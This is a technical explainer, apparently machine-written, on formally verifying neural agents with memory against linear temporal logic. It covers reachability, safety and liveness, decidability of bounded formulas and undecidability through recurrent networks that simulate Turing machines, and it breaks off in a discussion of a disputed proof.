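# Checking neural agents with memory against temporal logic, over finite and infinite executions

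## The system being checked: an agent with memory in a closed loop

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a program called a verifier, that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation it can reach. Engineers have applied it for decades to circuits and handwritten software, and more recently to neural agents. A neural agent is a controller whose decisions come from a neural network, which is a function with many numerical weights that a training algorithm has adjusted on data. Nobody wrote down the rules such an agent follows, so a verifier has to work from the weights.

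Some neural agents also have a memory, typically because they observe only part of their surroundings. In Cart Pole, a standard test problem, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, gave their agent the cart's position and the pole's angle, but no velocities. A single reading of the angle doesn't show which way the pole is moving, but the agent can work this out if it remembers the previous reading.

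The requirements concern behaviour over time. For example, a pole must never tip past a given angle, or a pendulum must eventually swing upright. Some requirements cover a fixed number of steps and others cover an execution that never ends. These need rather different kinds of proof, but both use the same model of agent and environment.

### The recurrent layer

The memory usually sits in a recurrent neural network, a network that feeds some of its own output back into itself at the next step. The basic building block is a recurrent layer, which Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, define by one formula. With o for the current observation and h for the hidden state, the vector of numbers that the agent carries from one step to the next, it reads:

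h′ = ReLU(Wₒ o + Wₕ h + b)

Here h′ is the updated hidden state. The matrices Wₒ and Wₕ hold the weights on the new observation and the old memory, and the vector b shifts the result. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, v), which the layer applies to each number separately. A further layer turns h′ into an action. If the actions are discrete, such as left or right, the network scores each action and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

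Since h′ depends on h, and h depended on the hidden state before it, the action can depend on every observation since the start. Two steps written out make this visible:

h₂ = ReLU(Wₒ o₂ + Wₕ ReLU(Wₒ o₁ + Wₕ h₀ + b) + b)

Nearly all the later methods rely on the fact that networks built from ReLU units are piecewise-linear. The graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces, flat for negative inputs and rising for positive ones, so finitely many linear pieces describe the whole network. A layer with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, and within any one pattern it is a linear function, which solvers can handle exactly. The difficulty is the number of patterns, since 32 units allow up to 4.3 billion in a single step.

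The environment has to be piecewise-linear too, and physical systems rarely are. The motion of a pendulum, for instance, involves sines. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, trained small ReLU networks to imitate the sine and cosine functions, and noted that the effect of such an approximation grows with the number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues call the piecewise-linear assumption "insignificant", because it covers ReLU policies and because linear pieces can approximate other systems as closely as one likes. That seems fair for ReLU agents but less so for an LSTM, a common recurrent network whose internal gates follow smooth curves, since the verifier would then be checking an approximation of the agent as well as of the environment. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement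 Learning Policies*, point out that transformers, which handle history through attention, also break the assumption.

### One step of the loop

Hosseini and colleagues describe the environment by a state x, a vector of real numbers such as positions, angles and velocities. At each step the agent receives an observation o(x), which may leave out part of x. From o(x) and the hidden state h, the agent's network computes an action a and a new hidden state h′, written r(o(x), h) = (a, h′). The environment then moves to a new state x′ in the set τ(x, a), which contains every state that may follow x when the agent takes action a. The agent next observes o(x′), so the system is a closed loop in which the agent's actions affect its later observations.

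The environment is deterministic if τ(x, a) always contains exactly one state, and non-deterministic if it can contain several, as when wind acts on a lunar lander. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, write this as x′ = f(x, a) + c, where the disturbance c may be any member of a fixed set. The model assigns no probabilities to the disturbances, so the verifier must cover every gust the model allows, however unlikely. A positive verdict is strong because it holds for all of them. But one very unlikely gust can be enough for a negative verdict, so whoever builds the model has to choose the set of disturbances with some care.

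The useful object to follow through time is the joint state (x, h), the environment's state together with the agent's hidden state. The environment's state alone does not settle what can happen next, because the agent may act differently in the same x depending on what it has stored. The pair does settle it:

e(x, h) = {(x′, h′) : x′ ∈ τ(x, a)}, where (a, h′) = r(o(x), h)

All the branching comes from τ, because the hidden state has only one possible successor. In effect, an agent with memory becomes a memoryless one in a larger state space, and the drawback is the size of that space. The physical state of Cart Pole has four numbers (two positions and two velocities), and an agent with a recurrent layer of 32 units brings the joint state to 36 numbers.

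The same scheme can include several agents. Each agent i has its own observation oᵢ, hidden state hᵢ and network rᵢ, and h now stands for the list of all the hidden states. The next state of the environment, τ(x, a₁, …, aₛ), depends on all the actions together, so one agent's behaviour can affect another. Checking each agent separately takes far less computation, but it can miss joint failures. For example, two robots may each make a reasonable move into the same gap. Marzari and colleagues list as an open question when separate checks are enough to establish the safety of the whole team.

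### Why single decisions are not enough

The most mature tools for checking neural networks examine one decision at a time. They take a set of possible inputs and determine whether the network can produce an unwanted output on any of them. An agent with memory also uses the contents of its memory as input, which this approach leaves out.

A simple pole-balancing agent might store only the previous angle as its hidden state. If it observes a lean of 0.05 radians to the right and the stored angle is 0.02, the pole is falling, and the cart should move right to get back under it. If the stored angle is instead 0.08, the pole is already swinging back, and a push to the right could throw it over to the other side. The right action depends on the hidden state as well as the observation, so whether the agent "acts safely at 0.05" can't be determined without specifying which hidden states to consider.

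In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) ask whether, for a fixed observation o, there is a feasible hidden state h for which the agent chooses an undesired action. A hidden state is feasible if some real history could have produced it. The difficulty is determining which hidden states are feasible. Suppose the pole's angle changes by at most 0.03 radians per step. Then a current angle of 0.05 never occurs together with a stored angle of −0.4. A check that lets the memory take any value between −0.4 and 0.4 includes that pair, so it may report a failure that can't occur, called a spurious counterexample. If the check instead restricts the memory to values seen in trial runs, it may miss a history that leads to a real failure.

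Marzari and Marchesini conclude that exact worst-case checking is the wrong aim for such agents, and they use sampling to estimate how often violations occur. They argue this partly by proving that measuring the volume of bad hidden states is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. That result does not apply to checking whether any reachable joint state is bad, which a verifier can sometimes do without measuring the volume. Their definition also covers only the current decision, not the later steps of the loop.

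Analysing the whole loop matters even when memory plays no part. Suppose a lane-keeping agent may err by one centimetre to the right at each step, and a check of single decisions tolerates errors of up to two centimetres. Every decision passes the check, but if nothing corrects the drift, a half-metre margin is gone after fifty steps. The agent may well correct it, but that depends on how it responds to the positions its own errors have produced, which only an analysis of the whole loop can show. Marzari and colleagues make the general point in their survey that a policy that is robust at every single step can still violate safety as errors compound.

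### Executions, reachable sets and verdicts

An execution, or path, is an infinite sequence of joint states (x₀, h₀), (x₁, h₁), (x₂, h₂), … in which each pair is a possible successor of the one before. A finite execution is a finite prefix of such a sequence. The initial environment state x₀ comes from a set X₀, and the initial hidden state h₀ comes from a set H₀, which often contains only the zero vector.

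A system S satisfies a requirement φ, written S ⊨ φ, if every execution from every initial pair meets φ. This covers all the starting points, usually infinitely many, and all the choices the environment can make along the way. Simulation cannot establish this, because ten thousand simulated landings test only ten thousand starting points, each with one sequence of gusts. As Akintunde and colleagues observed in 2018, test data can give statistical guarantees at most. Simulation can refute a requirement, however, since one crash within the model is enough to show that "the lander never crashes" is false for that model.

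Verifiers cover all executions at once by working with sets of joint states. The reachable set P⁽ᵗ⁾ contains every joint state the system can be in after t steps. The initial set, P⁽⁰⁾ = X₀ × H₀, pairs every initial environment state with every initial hidden state, and each later set contains all the successors of the joint states in the previous set. For a piecewise-linear system, these sets can break into a very large number of pieces, so many methods replace them with simpler sets, such as boxes that record only the lowest and highest value of each coordinate of the joint state. A box that contains the whole reachable set is an over-approximation.

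The box over-approximates the set of reachable joint states, so if no state in it violates the requirement, no reachable state does, and the proof holds. If some state in the box does violate the requirement, the result is Unknown, because that state may be unreachable. Bacci and colleagues' procedure therefore ends inconclusively as soon as the enlarged set contains a bad state. Boxes are especially imprecise for agents with memory. In the pole example, the current angle and the stored angle are always close together, but a box keeps a separate range for each and can include pairs that are far apart. This reintroduces the infeasible histories described in the previous section.

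A verifier is sound if every True or False verdict it gives is correct, even if it sometimes answers Unknown, and complete if it never answers Unknown. Neither property is worth much alone, since a program that always answers Unknown is sound and one that always answers True is complete. Methods based on boxes are typically sound but incomplete. Exact encodings of the piecewise-linear constraints can be both sound and complete, but they require much more computation. Usage of the terms varies a little. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, call one of their search procedures complete although it can answer Unknown, and they prove that its False verdicts are correct, which is a soundness property.

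### A small example network

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate their methods on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which may take any value between 0 and 1, afresh at every step. Two ordinary units compute

y₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

and a single recurrent unit, which is both the memory and the output, computes

z′ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z), with z = 0 at the start.

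This example has no physical environment. The inputs x₁ and x₂ serve as observations, and the system is non-deterministic because they can be chosen freely. If the inputs are 0.2 and 0.9, then y₁ = 0.7 and y₂ = 1.1, and the memory value z changes from 0 to ReLU(−0.4) = 0, so it stays the same. If z were 0.5, the same inputs would change it to 0.1. A verifier has to determine which values the memory can hold, such as whether z can ever be 0.5. The requirement to check is that z is at most 2 after two steps and after three.

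### From feed-forward agents to temporal logic

The methods for checking such systems grew out of work on agents without memory. In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues studied agents with feed-forward networks, which have no recurrent part, in deterministic environments that the agents observe in full. Their procedure for a fixed number of steps was sound and complete. They also described a procedure for an arbitrary number of steps, which stops once no new states appear. It was sound but incomplete, because new states may keep appearing forever. Their toolkit implemented only the fixed-step checks.

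A year later, *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) extended verification to recurrent agents and allowed partial observation. It checked bounded executions by converting each recurrent network into a larger feed-forward one. The environment was still deterministic, and the requirements were simple, such as a condition that must hold after exactly k steps.

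Methods for infinite executions also began with memoryless agents. Bacci and colleagues presented their 2021 method as the first to verify the safety of neural controllers over unbounded time, and they demonstrated it on feed-forward networks in three control problems. In a three-page extended abstract in 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio claimed the first sound method for recurrent agents that checks whether a condition holds at every step forever in a non-deterministic environment. The 2025 framework of Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti added support for multiple agents and for all of linear temporal logic, a language in which requirements such as "always" and "eventually" can be nested. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues still count recurrent policies among the main open challenges, and they name scalability as the dominant bottleneck for any method that reasons about the closed loop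 over many steps.

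## What a requirement says about finite and infinite executions

A verifier can check a requirement such as "the pole never tips too far" only if it is written in a form with one exact meaning. The usual form is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed it for specifying programs, and engineers have since applied it to robots and aircraft, as Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues recount in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023).

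The smallest formulas, called atoms, are linear inequalities over the environment's state x. Hosseini and Lomuscio write an atom as c·x < d, where the vector c holds one weight for each coordinate of x and d is a number. In Cart Pole, x consists of the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity ω. The weights (0, 0, 1, 0) with d = 0.2 give θ < 0.2. With the same d, the weights (0, 0, 1, 0.5) give θ + 0.5ω < 0.2, which is stricter when the pole is falling to the right. "And", "or" and "not" combine atoms into constraints, so "balanced" can stand for −0.2 < θ ∧ θ < 0.2. These constraints can't describe a round landing zone exactly, so it is usually approximated by a polygon. If the requirement is to stay inside the circle, the polygon should lie inside the circle, so that a proof for the polygon also holds for the circle.

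The hidden state h does not appear in the atoms, because the requirements concern what happens in the environment. A requirement on actions, such as "never push left twice in a row", can be expressed only if the environment's state records the last action.

### The temporal operators

A constraint describes a single moment, and the temporal operators extend it over an execution. In the table, p and q can be constraints or longer formulas.

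| Formula | It holds on an execution if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ○p (next) | p holds one step later | After one push, the pole leans less than 0.1 radians |
| □p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | The pole stays balanced |
| ◇p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | The pendulum gets upright |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that | The lander descends slowly until it touches down |
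| p R q (release) | q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, or forever if p never holds | Touchdown releases the lander from its speed limit |

Until and release are easy to confuse, but they place different requirements on the lander. The formula slow U landed requires a touchdown, but "slow" only has to hold before it, so a lander that descends gently for a hundred steps and hits the ground at high speed on the next one satisfies the formula. The formula landed R slow requires the lander to be slow at touchdown too, but a lander that hovers forever satisfies it. An engineer probably wants (landed R slow) ∧ ◇landed.

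Next and until are enough to define the other operators. ◇p is short for true U p, □p is ¬◇¬p (p never fails), and p R q is ¬(¬p U ¬q).

Formulas can also be nested, and small changes in the nesting can greatly change what they require. A pendulum satisfies ◇upright if it swings through the top once, even if it then falls and stays down. ◇□upright requires the pendulum to stay upright forever from some step on. □◇upright requires it to be upright infinitely often, so a pendulum that keeps spinning round can satisfy it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call ◇□p a stability requirement and □◇p a progress requirement. They also list response requirements, □(p ⇒ ◇q), such as "whenever the cart is near the end of the track, it later returns to the middle".

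### From one execution to the whole system

The operators are defined on a single execution, whereas S ⊨ φ means that φ holds on every execution of S. Exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true on any single execution, but S ⊨ φ and S ⊨ ¬φ are both false if φ holds on some executions of S and not on others.

Suppose a lander touches down safely in calm air but crashes in certain gusts. "The lander never crashes" (□¬crash) is false for this system because some executions end in a crash. Its negation, "the lander eventually crashes" (◇crash), is also false because the calm executions contain no crash. A False verdict on □¬crash therefore means that at least one execution leads to a crash, whereas S ⊨ ◇crash requires that all of them do. The two claims coincide only if the system has a single execution, as when a deterministic environment starts from one known state.

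S fails to satisfy φ exactly when some execution satisfies ¬φ, so we can use a verifier to check whether something is possible. No LTL formula by itself requires that *some* execution gets the pendulum upright, because S satisfies a formula only if all its executions do. But if a sound verifier returns False for □¬upright, then at least one execution gets the pendulum upright.

"And" and "or" also behave differently when a requirement must hold on every execution. A system satisfies φ ∧ ψ exactly when it satisfies both parts, so a verifier can check them separately. A verifier can't do this for φ ∨ ψ, because a system can satisfy it without satisfying either part. For example, if a gust may tip the pole left or right, every execution satisfies ○(left ∨ right), but the system satisfies neither ○left nor ○right.

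### Requirements with a step limit

Many requirements come with a deadline or a fixed duration. Writing ○ᵏp for k applications of ○, so that p must hold after exactly k steps, one can define limited versions of the other operators as finite combinations:

□≤k p = p ∧ ○p ∧ ○²p ∧ … ∧ ○ᵏp

◇≤k p = p ∨ ○p ∨ ○²p ∨ … ∨ ○ᵏp

p U≤k q = q ∨ (p ∧ ○q) ∨ (p ∧ ○p ∧ ○²q) ∨ … ∨ (p ∧ ○p ∧ … ∧ ○ᵏ⁻¹p ∧ ○ᵏq)

Each part of the last formula covers one step at which q could hold. Counting starts at step 0, so □≤k p concerns k + 1 states.

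A formula is bounded if its only temporal operators are ○ and these limited operators. Whether it holds on an execution then depends only on the states up to a fixed step, called the horizon. The limits of nested operators add up, so the horizon of □≤3 ◇≤5 p is 8, because the last window starts at step 3 and ends five steps later. A formula such as □p or ◇p has no horizon and is unbounded. For piecewise-linear systems, the bounded problem is decidable but the unbounded one is not, so no algorithm can always reach a verdict on unbounded formulas.

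### Three specification languages

The three main papers on recurrent agents accept increasingly rich requirements. In all of them the atoms concern the environment's state.

| Paper | Year | Temporal formulas | Constraints C | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | 2019 | ○ᵏC, C U≤k C | comparisons joined by "or" | no |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio | 2023 | ○ᵏC, C U≤k C, □C | linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not" | no |
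| Hosseini and colleagues | 2025 | all of LTL, bounded and unbounded | linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not" | yes |

The 2019 language can be used to check some requirements for which it has no dedicated operator. Each of its comparisons compares one coordinate with a number or another coordinate. It has no □≤k, but a user can check ○⁰C, ○¹C and so on up to ○ᵏC separately, because a conjunction holds on all executions exactly when each of its parts does. ◇≤k C can be written as true U≤k C.

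The missing "and" inside constraints is a more serious limitation. Akintunde and colleagues left it out because their procedure passes the negation of a constraint to a solver, and the negation of an "or" is a list of inequalities that must all hold. Two separate checks, one for each end of the interval, are enough for "after k steps the angle lies between −0.1 and 0.1", but not for "the angle lies in this interval at some point within k steps". A fast pendulum may be at 0.3 radians at one step and −0.3 at the next, so that it satisfies θ ≥ −0.1 at the first step and θ ≤ 0.1 at the second without being inside the interval at either. A user could get round this by adding |θ| to the state as an extra coordinate.

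The 2023 language removes this restriction and adds □C, its only unbounded formula. It still has no ◇C, which can't be written as ¬□¬C because the language allows "not" only on constraints, not on temporal formulas. Checking □¬C doesn't solve the problem, because a verdict of False would show only that some execution reaches C, not that all of them do. Requirements such as "the pendulum always gets upright eventually" or "it keeps returning to upright" therefore couldn't be expressed until the 2025 framework. Even there, the verifier may return Unknown for a formula it accepts.

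### Safety and liveness

Requirements on infinite executions differ in what we can learn about them from a finite part of an execution. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the basic distinction for programs that run several processes at once. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". Lamport's standard examples were that a program never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and that it does stop (liveness).

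These definitions were informal. As Lamport recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), he made safety precise in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness a year later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Their definitions are:

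- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that puts the whole sequence in P.

By these definitions □p is a safety property, because once p has failed, nothing later in the execution can make □p true. For example, Akintunde and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with 16 recurrent units to keep a pendulum upright, and required the angle to be above −π/70, about −0.045 radians, after three steps. Their tool returned an execution in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the agent pushes it in the same direction at each step, and the angle ends at −0.046. These three steps also refute □(θ > −π/70), whatever the agent does afterwards. But no finite part of a single execution can prove that formula, because a later step might violate it.

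The reverse is true of ◇p, which is a liveness property as long as some state satisfies p. One upright state is enough to show that ◇upright holds on an execution, but a thousand steps without one don't refute it, because the pendulum might be upright at step 1,001. A finite prefix can neither prove nor refute □◇p, because after the prefix p may never hold again or may hold infinitely often.

The definition of liveness allows a finite execution to be continued by any sequence of states, including one the system could never produce. If the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum, ◇upright is still a liveness property, and the observed angles alone still can't refute it. But a verifier also has access to the network and the environment. If a finite execution returns to an earlier joint state (x, h) and the pendulum has never been upright, the system can repeat the steps in between forever, which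 refutes ◇upright for the system.

Until combines both kinds of property. Alpern and Schneider split it into the safety property that p doesn't fail before q arrives and the liveness property that q does arrive. In LTL the split is

p U q = (q R (p ∨ q)) ∧ ◇q

Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. This split is useful because the two parts call for different proofs. Proving safety usually means finding a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving liveness typically means finding a quantity that keeps falling until the required event occurs and that can't fall forever.

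### Why a step limit changes the claim

By Alpern and Schneider's definition, ◇≤k p is a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen, as liveness properties do. If p has not occurred by step k, no continuation can satisfy the formula. Every bounded formula is also a safety property, because the states up to the horizon determine whether it holds. Alpern and Schneider also showed that the only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the trivial one that contains every sequence. Adding a step limit to a liveness requirement therefore never produces another liveness requirement, unless the result is trivially true.

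For the two simplest operators, the limit weakens "always", because □p implies □≤k p, and strengthens "eventually", because ◇≤k p implies ◇p. A failure of □≤k p therefore refutes □p, and a proof of ◇≤k p also proves ◇p. The converses fail. For example, suppose p requires the earlier lane-keeping agent, which drifts one centimetre per step without correcting itself, to stay less than 50 centimetres off course. Then □≤49 p is true, even though p fails at the next step.

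A system can satisfy ◇p even if it fails ◇≤k p for every k. Suppose a system has one number x, which starts above 0 and no higher than 1, and doubles at every step. Every execution eventually reaches x ≥ 1, so the system satisfies ◇(x ≥ 1). But the smaller the starting value, the longer this takes. It takes 10 steps from 1/1,000 and 20 from 1/1,000,000. For every k, some starting value needs more than k steps, so the system doesn't satisfy ◇≤k(x ≥ 1) for any k.

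Whether a requirement should have a time bound depends on the use. A pendulum that takes a million steps to get upright satisfies ◇upright, so most engineers would prefer a deadline of, say, 200 steps. For "never crash", the unbounded version is usually better, unless something switches the machine off after k steps.

With nested operators, a bounded formula may neither imply the unbounded one nor follow from it. For example, checking □≤k ◇≤k p does not settle whether □◇p, "p keeps recurring", holds. The bounded formula requires that for each starting step i from 0 to k, p holds at some step in the window from i to i + k. With k = 50, the windows range from steps 0–50 to steps 50–100, and all of them contain step 50. A pendulum that is upright only at step 50 therefore satisfies □≤50 ◇≤50 upright but violates □◇upright. Conversely, a pendulum that first becomes upright at step 51 and stays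 there satisfies □◇upright but violates the bounded formula, because it is not upright at any step from 0 to 50.

Similar executions exist for any other k, one with its only visit at step k and one with its first visit at step k + 1. So knowing whether an execution satisfies the bounded formula isn't enough to tell whether it satisfies the unbounded one. A longer horizon doesn't help, because □◇p puts no limit on the time between visits. A pendulum that is upright only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies □◇p, though each wait is about ten times as long as the one before.

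## Why the finite problem can be decided and the infinite one cannot

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm stops with the correct answer on every instance. Here an instance is a piecewise-linear system S and a formula φ, and the question is whether S ⊨ φ. In 2025 Hosseini and colleagues proved it decidable for bounded formulas and undecidable for LTL as a whole. Both theorems are correct, given one mild assumption, but each published proof contains a step that doesn't work as written. The steps are easy to repair, and the repairs show what each theorem depends on.

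### Turning a bounded formula into constraints

Suppose the requirement is ○(p ∨ ○p), where p is θ < 0.2, so the pole's angle must be below 0.2 after one step or after two. The operator ○ can move inwards past "and", "or" and "not" without changing the meaning, because each step of an execution leads to exactly one next state. This gives ○p ∨ ○²p, which is the same as θ₁ < 0.2 ∨ θ₂ < 0.2, where θᵢ is the angle at step i. The same method turns any formula with horizon k into a Boolean combination of linear inequalities over the states x₀, …, xₖ, with no temporal operators left.

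The system becomes a list of constraints too. The unknowns are the joint states (x₀, h₀), …, (xₖ, hₖ). The first must lie in the initial set, and each later one must be a successor of the one before. Since the system is piecewise-linear, finitely many linear constraints express this. A ReLU unit with input v and output y, for example, contributes two alternatives:

(v ≥ 0 and y = v) or (v ≤ 0 and y = 0)

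An extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, records which alternative applies.

Each further step adds another copy of the same constraints. Hosseini and colleagues show that if the constraints for one step contain m variables of a given kind, the constraints for the states reachable after t steps contain at most (t + 1)m such variables. For an agent with 32 recurrent units, the recurrent layer therefore needs at most 11 × 32 = 352 binary variables for ten steps.

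To check φ, a verifier adds its negation ¬φ to this list and tests whether all the constraints have a common solution. A solution is the beginning of an execution that violates φ. If no solution exists, φ holds on every execution.

An algorithm can always answer this question. After it fixes every δ at 0 or 1 and chooses one alternative for each "or" in ¬φ, only linear inequalities over real numbers remain, and linear programming determines exactly whether they have a solution. There are finitely many ways to make these choices, so the algorithm could try them all. The weights and constants must be rational so that a computer can handle them exactly.

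The problem is still hard. With 352 variables there are about 10¹⁰⁶ combinations, and practical solvers depend on ruling out most of them early. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for memoryless agents and a bounded language that can mix "on some path" with "on all paths". Checking these agents against formulas in that language is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

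The argument also assumes that every reachable joint state has at least one successor. Executions are infinite, but Hosseini and colleagues define the environment so that τ(x, a) may be empty. A run that gets stuck in such a dead end is not part of any execution, so a violation found on it shouldn't count. Most environment models satisfy this assumption, or can be made to, for instance by letting a crashed lander stay where it is.

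### A gap in the published proof

Hosseini and colleagues reach the theorem by a different route. They first show that S ⊨ ○ᵗ(c·x ≤ d), a single inequality at a single step, is decidable. They then extend this to combinations with the lemma that if S ⊨ φ and S ⊨ ψ are decidable, so are S ⊨ φ ∧ ψ, S ⊨ φ ∨ ψ and S ⊨ ¬φ. They present the lemma as an immediate consequence, without a separate proof, and keep it unchanged in the conference version. The following counterexample appears in neither version.

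Let the environment's state be a single number x that starts at either 0 or 1, and let φ be x ≤ 0 and ψ be x ≥ 1. Each starting state satisfies only one of the two formulas, so S satisfies φ ∨ ψ but neither φ nor ψ. If x can also start at ½, the verdicts on φ and ψ are still both False, but the verdict on φ ∨ ψ changes from True to False. Therefore, no procedure can work out the verdict on φ ∨ ψ from the verdicts on φ and ψ alone.

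Negation has the same problem. S ⊨ φ is False both when x can start at 0 or 1 and when x can start only at 1, but S ⊨ ¬φ is True only in the second case.

The fix is to negate the whole formula before looking for an execution, as in the constraint argument above. On a single execution, φ ∨ ψ fails exactly when φ and ψ both fail, so the verifier looks for one starting state with x > 0 and x < 1. There is none among the starting states 0 and 1, so the verdict is True, but if ½ is added, the solver finds it and the verdict is False. Every bounded formula is a finite combination of inequalities over a single execution, so this method works for all of them and the decidability theorem holds without the lemma.

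### A neural network that runs a Turing machine

The undecidability theorem relies on the halting problem. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with finitely many control states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it eventually halts. If a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, then a verifier that could decide every question about the network's future could solve the halting problem, so no such verifier can exist.

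*On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) showed that recurrent networks can do this. Hosseini and colleagues cite the journal version, which has the same title (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995). The network has a fixed number of units and rational weights. Each unit applies the function σ, which sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and leaves other values unchanged.

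A fixed number of units has to hold a tape of unlimited length, so the tape goes into the digits of the units' values. The construction cuts the tape at the head and treats the two halves as stacks, with the symbols nearest the head on top. It stores each stack as one number q in base 4, writing the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it becomes 0.31 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The stack operations are then simple arithmetic:

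| Operation | Calculation | Result for q = 13/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) | σ(1.25) = 1 |
| Remove a top symbol 1 | 4q − 3 | 1/4, a stack holding only 0 |
| Add the symbol 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 29/64, or 0.131 in base 4 |

The network reads a stack's top symbol by computing σ(4q − 2), where q is the stack's value. If the top symbol is 0, q is below 1/2 and σ(4q − 2) is 0. If it is 1, q is at least 3/4 and σ(4q − 2) is 1. No stack has a value from 1/2 up to 3/4, so a continuous function can rise from 0 to 1 there. Other units track the machine's control state, and one unit stays at 0 until the machine halts, when it becomes 1.

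The network needs no input after the start, since its initial state can contain the data. All it does is repeatedly apply one continuous piecewise-linear map, x′ = σ(Ax + c), where A is a matrix of weights and c is a vector. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that it is also undecidable whether such a system ever reaches an equilibrium, a state it then stays in.

The argument needs one more step for agents with ReLU units. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) uses the identity σ(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) to replace each σ unit with two ReLU units. For every Turing machine M, this gives a ReLU network with rational weights and two special units, n₁ and n₂. If M halts after T steps, n₁ − n₂ equals 1 at step T and 0 at every other step. If M never halts, the difference is always 0.

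### From halting to "eventually"

In their proof, Hosseini and colleagues let a recurrent agent act in an environment that copies its action, so τ(x, a) = a. They cite a theorem of Chen and colleagues (Theorem 8) for the claim that ◇(a₁ > c), "the first output eventually exceeds c", is undecidable for a given c between 0 and 1.

That theorem, by Chen and colleagues, concerns a different problem. They treat the network as a language model, which gives every string a weight, and prove that no algorithm can always determine whether some string has a weight above c. The weight is the product of the probabilities of all the string's symbols, not an output at one step, and those probabilities come from the softmax function, whose exponentials are not piecewise-linear.

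The paper's earlier result about n₁ and n₂ supplies the missing step. Suppose the agent ignores its observations, runs the network for M and outputs a = n₁ − n₂. The environment copies this number into its state x, which starts at 0. Then S ⊨ ◇(x > ½) holds exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that decided whether the formula holds would also decide whether M halts. The system is deterministic and has a single starting state, so it has only one execution, and S ⊨ □(x ≤ ½) holds exactly when M never halts. "Always" is therefore undecidable too, even without wind or uncertainty about the starting state.

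The problem remains undecidable even when the agent is fixed. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a description on its tape, and Chen and colleagues report that the 1995 construction simulates a universal machine with 886 units, or 1,772 after the conversion to ReLU. No algorithm can determine, for every initial hidden state of this agent, whether its output ever exceeds ½.

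This is consistent with the theorem on bounded formulas, because checking "x exceeds ½ within k steps" for the agent that runs M only requires running M for about k steps, which always finishes. A verifier could try k = 1, 2, 3, ... and would eventually detect that M halts, if it does. If M never halts, the search never ends, and the verifier can't compute in advance a k at which it could safely stop, because that would solve the halting problem. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for networks whose string weights add up to 1: no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of its highest-weighted string.

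The example also shows why the bounded theorem must require every state to have a successor. Suppose we changed the environment so that states with x > ½ had no successor. If M halts, the system would have no infinite execution, so it would trivially satisfy every formula, even the contradiction x < 0 ∧ x > 0. If M doesn't halt, the system would have an infinite execution, and the contradiction would fail on it. Checking a formula with horizon 0 would then be as hard as the halting problem.

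The lemma about "or" is false for unbounded formulas, not just unproven. For a counterexample, we can add a number s to the state that starts at 0 or 1 and never changes, and write "halted" for x > ½. S never satisfies ◇halted ∧ s ≤ 0, because the execution with s = 1 violates it, and never satisfies ◇halted ∧ s ≥ 1, because the execution with s = 0 violates it. Both verdicts are always False, so they are trivially decidable. But joining the two formulas with "or" gives a formula equivalent to ◇halted on this system, and ◇halted is undecidable.

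### The dispute over the step function

Akintunde and colleagues had already published an undecidability theorem for memoryless agents in 2021. Their proof also stores a tape in the decimal digits of numbers, using the digits 0, 1 and 2. They read the top digit by multiplying the stored number by ten and applying the floor function ⌊x⌋, which rounds x down to a whole number. The proof includes a ReLU network that is meant to compute this function for x from 0 up to 3.

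Hosseini and colleagues object in a footnote that no ReLU network can compute ⌊x⌋. A ReLU network combines finitely many continuous functions, so its output is continuous, but ⌊x⌋ jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1.

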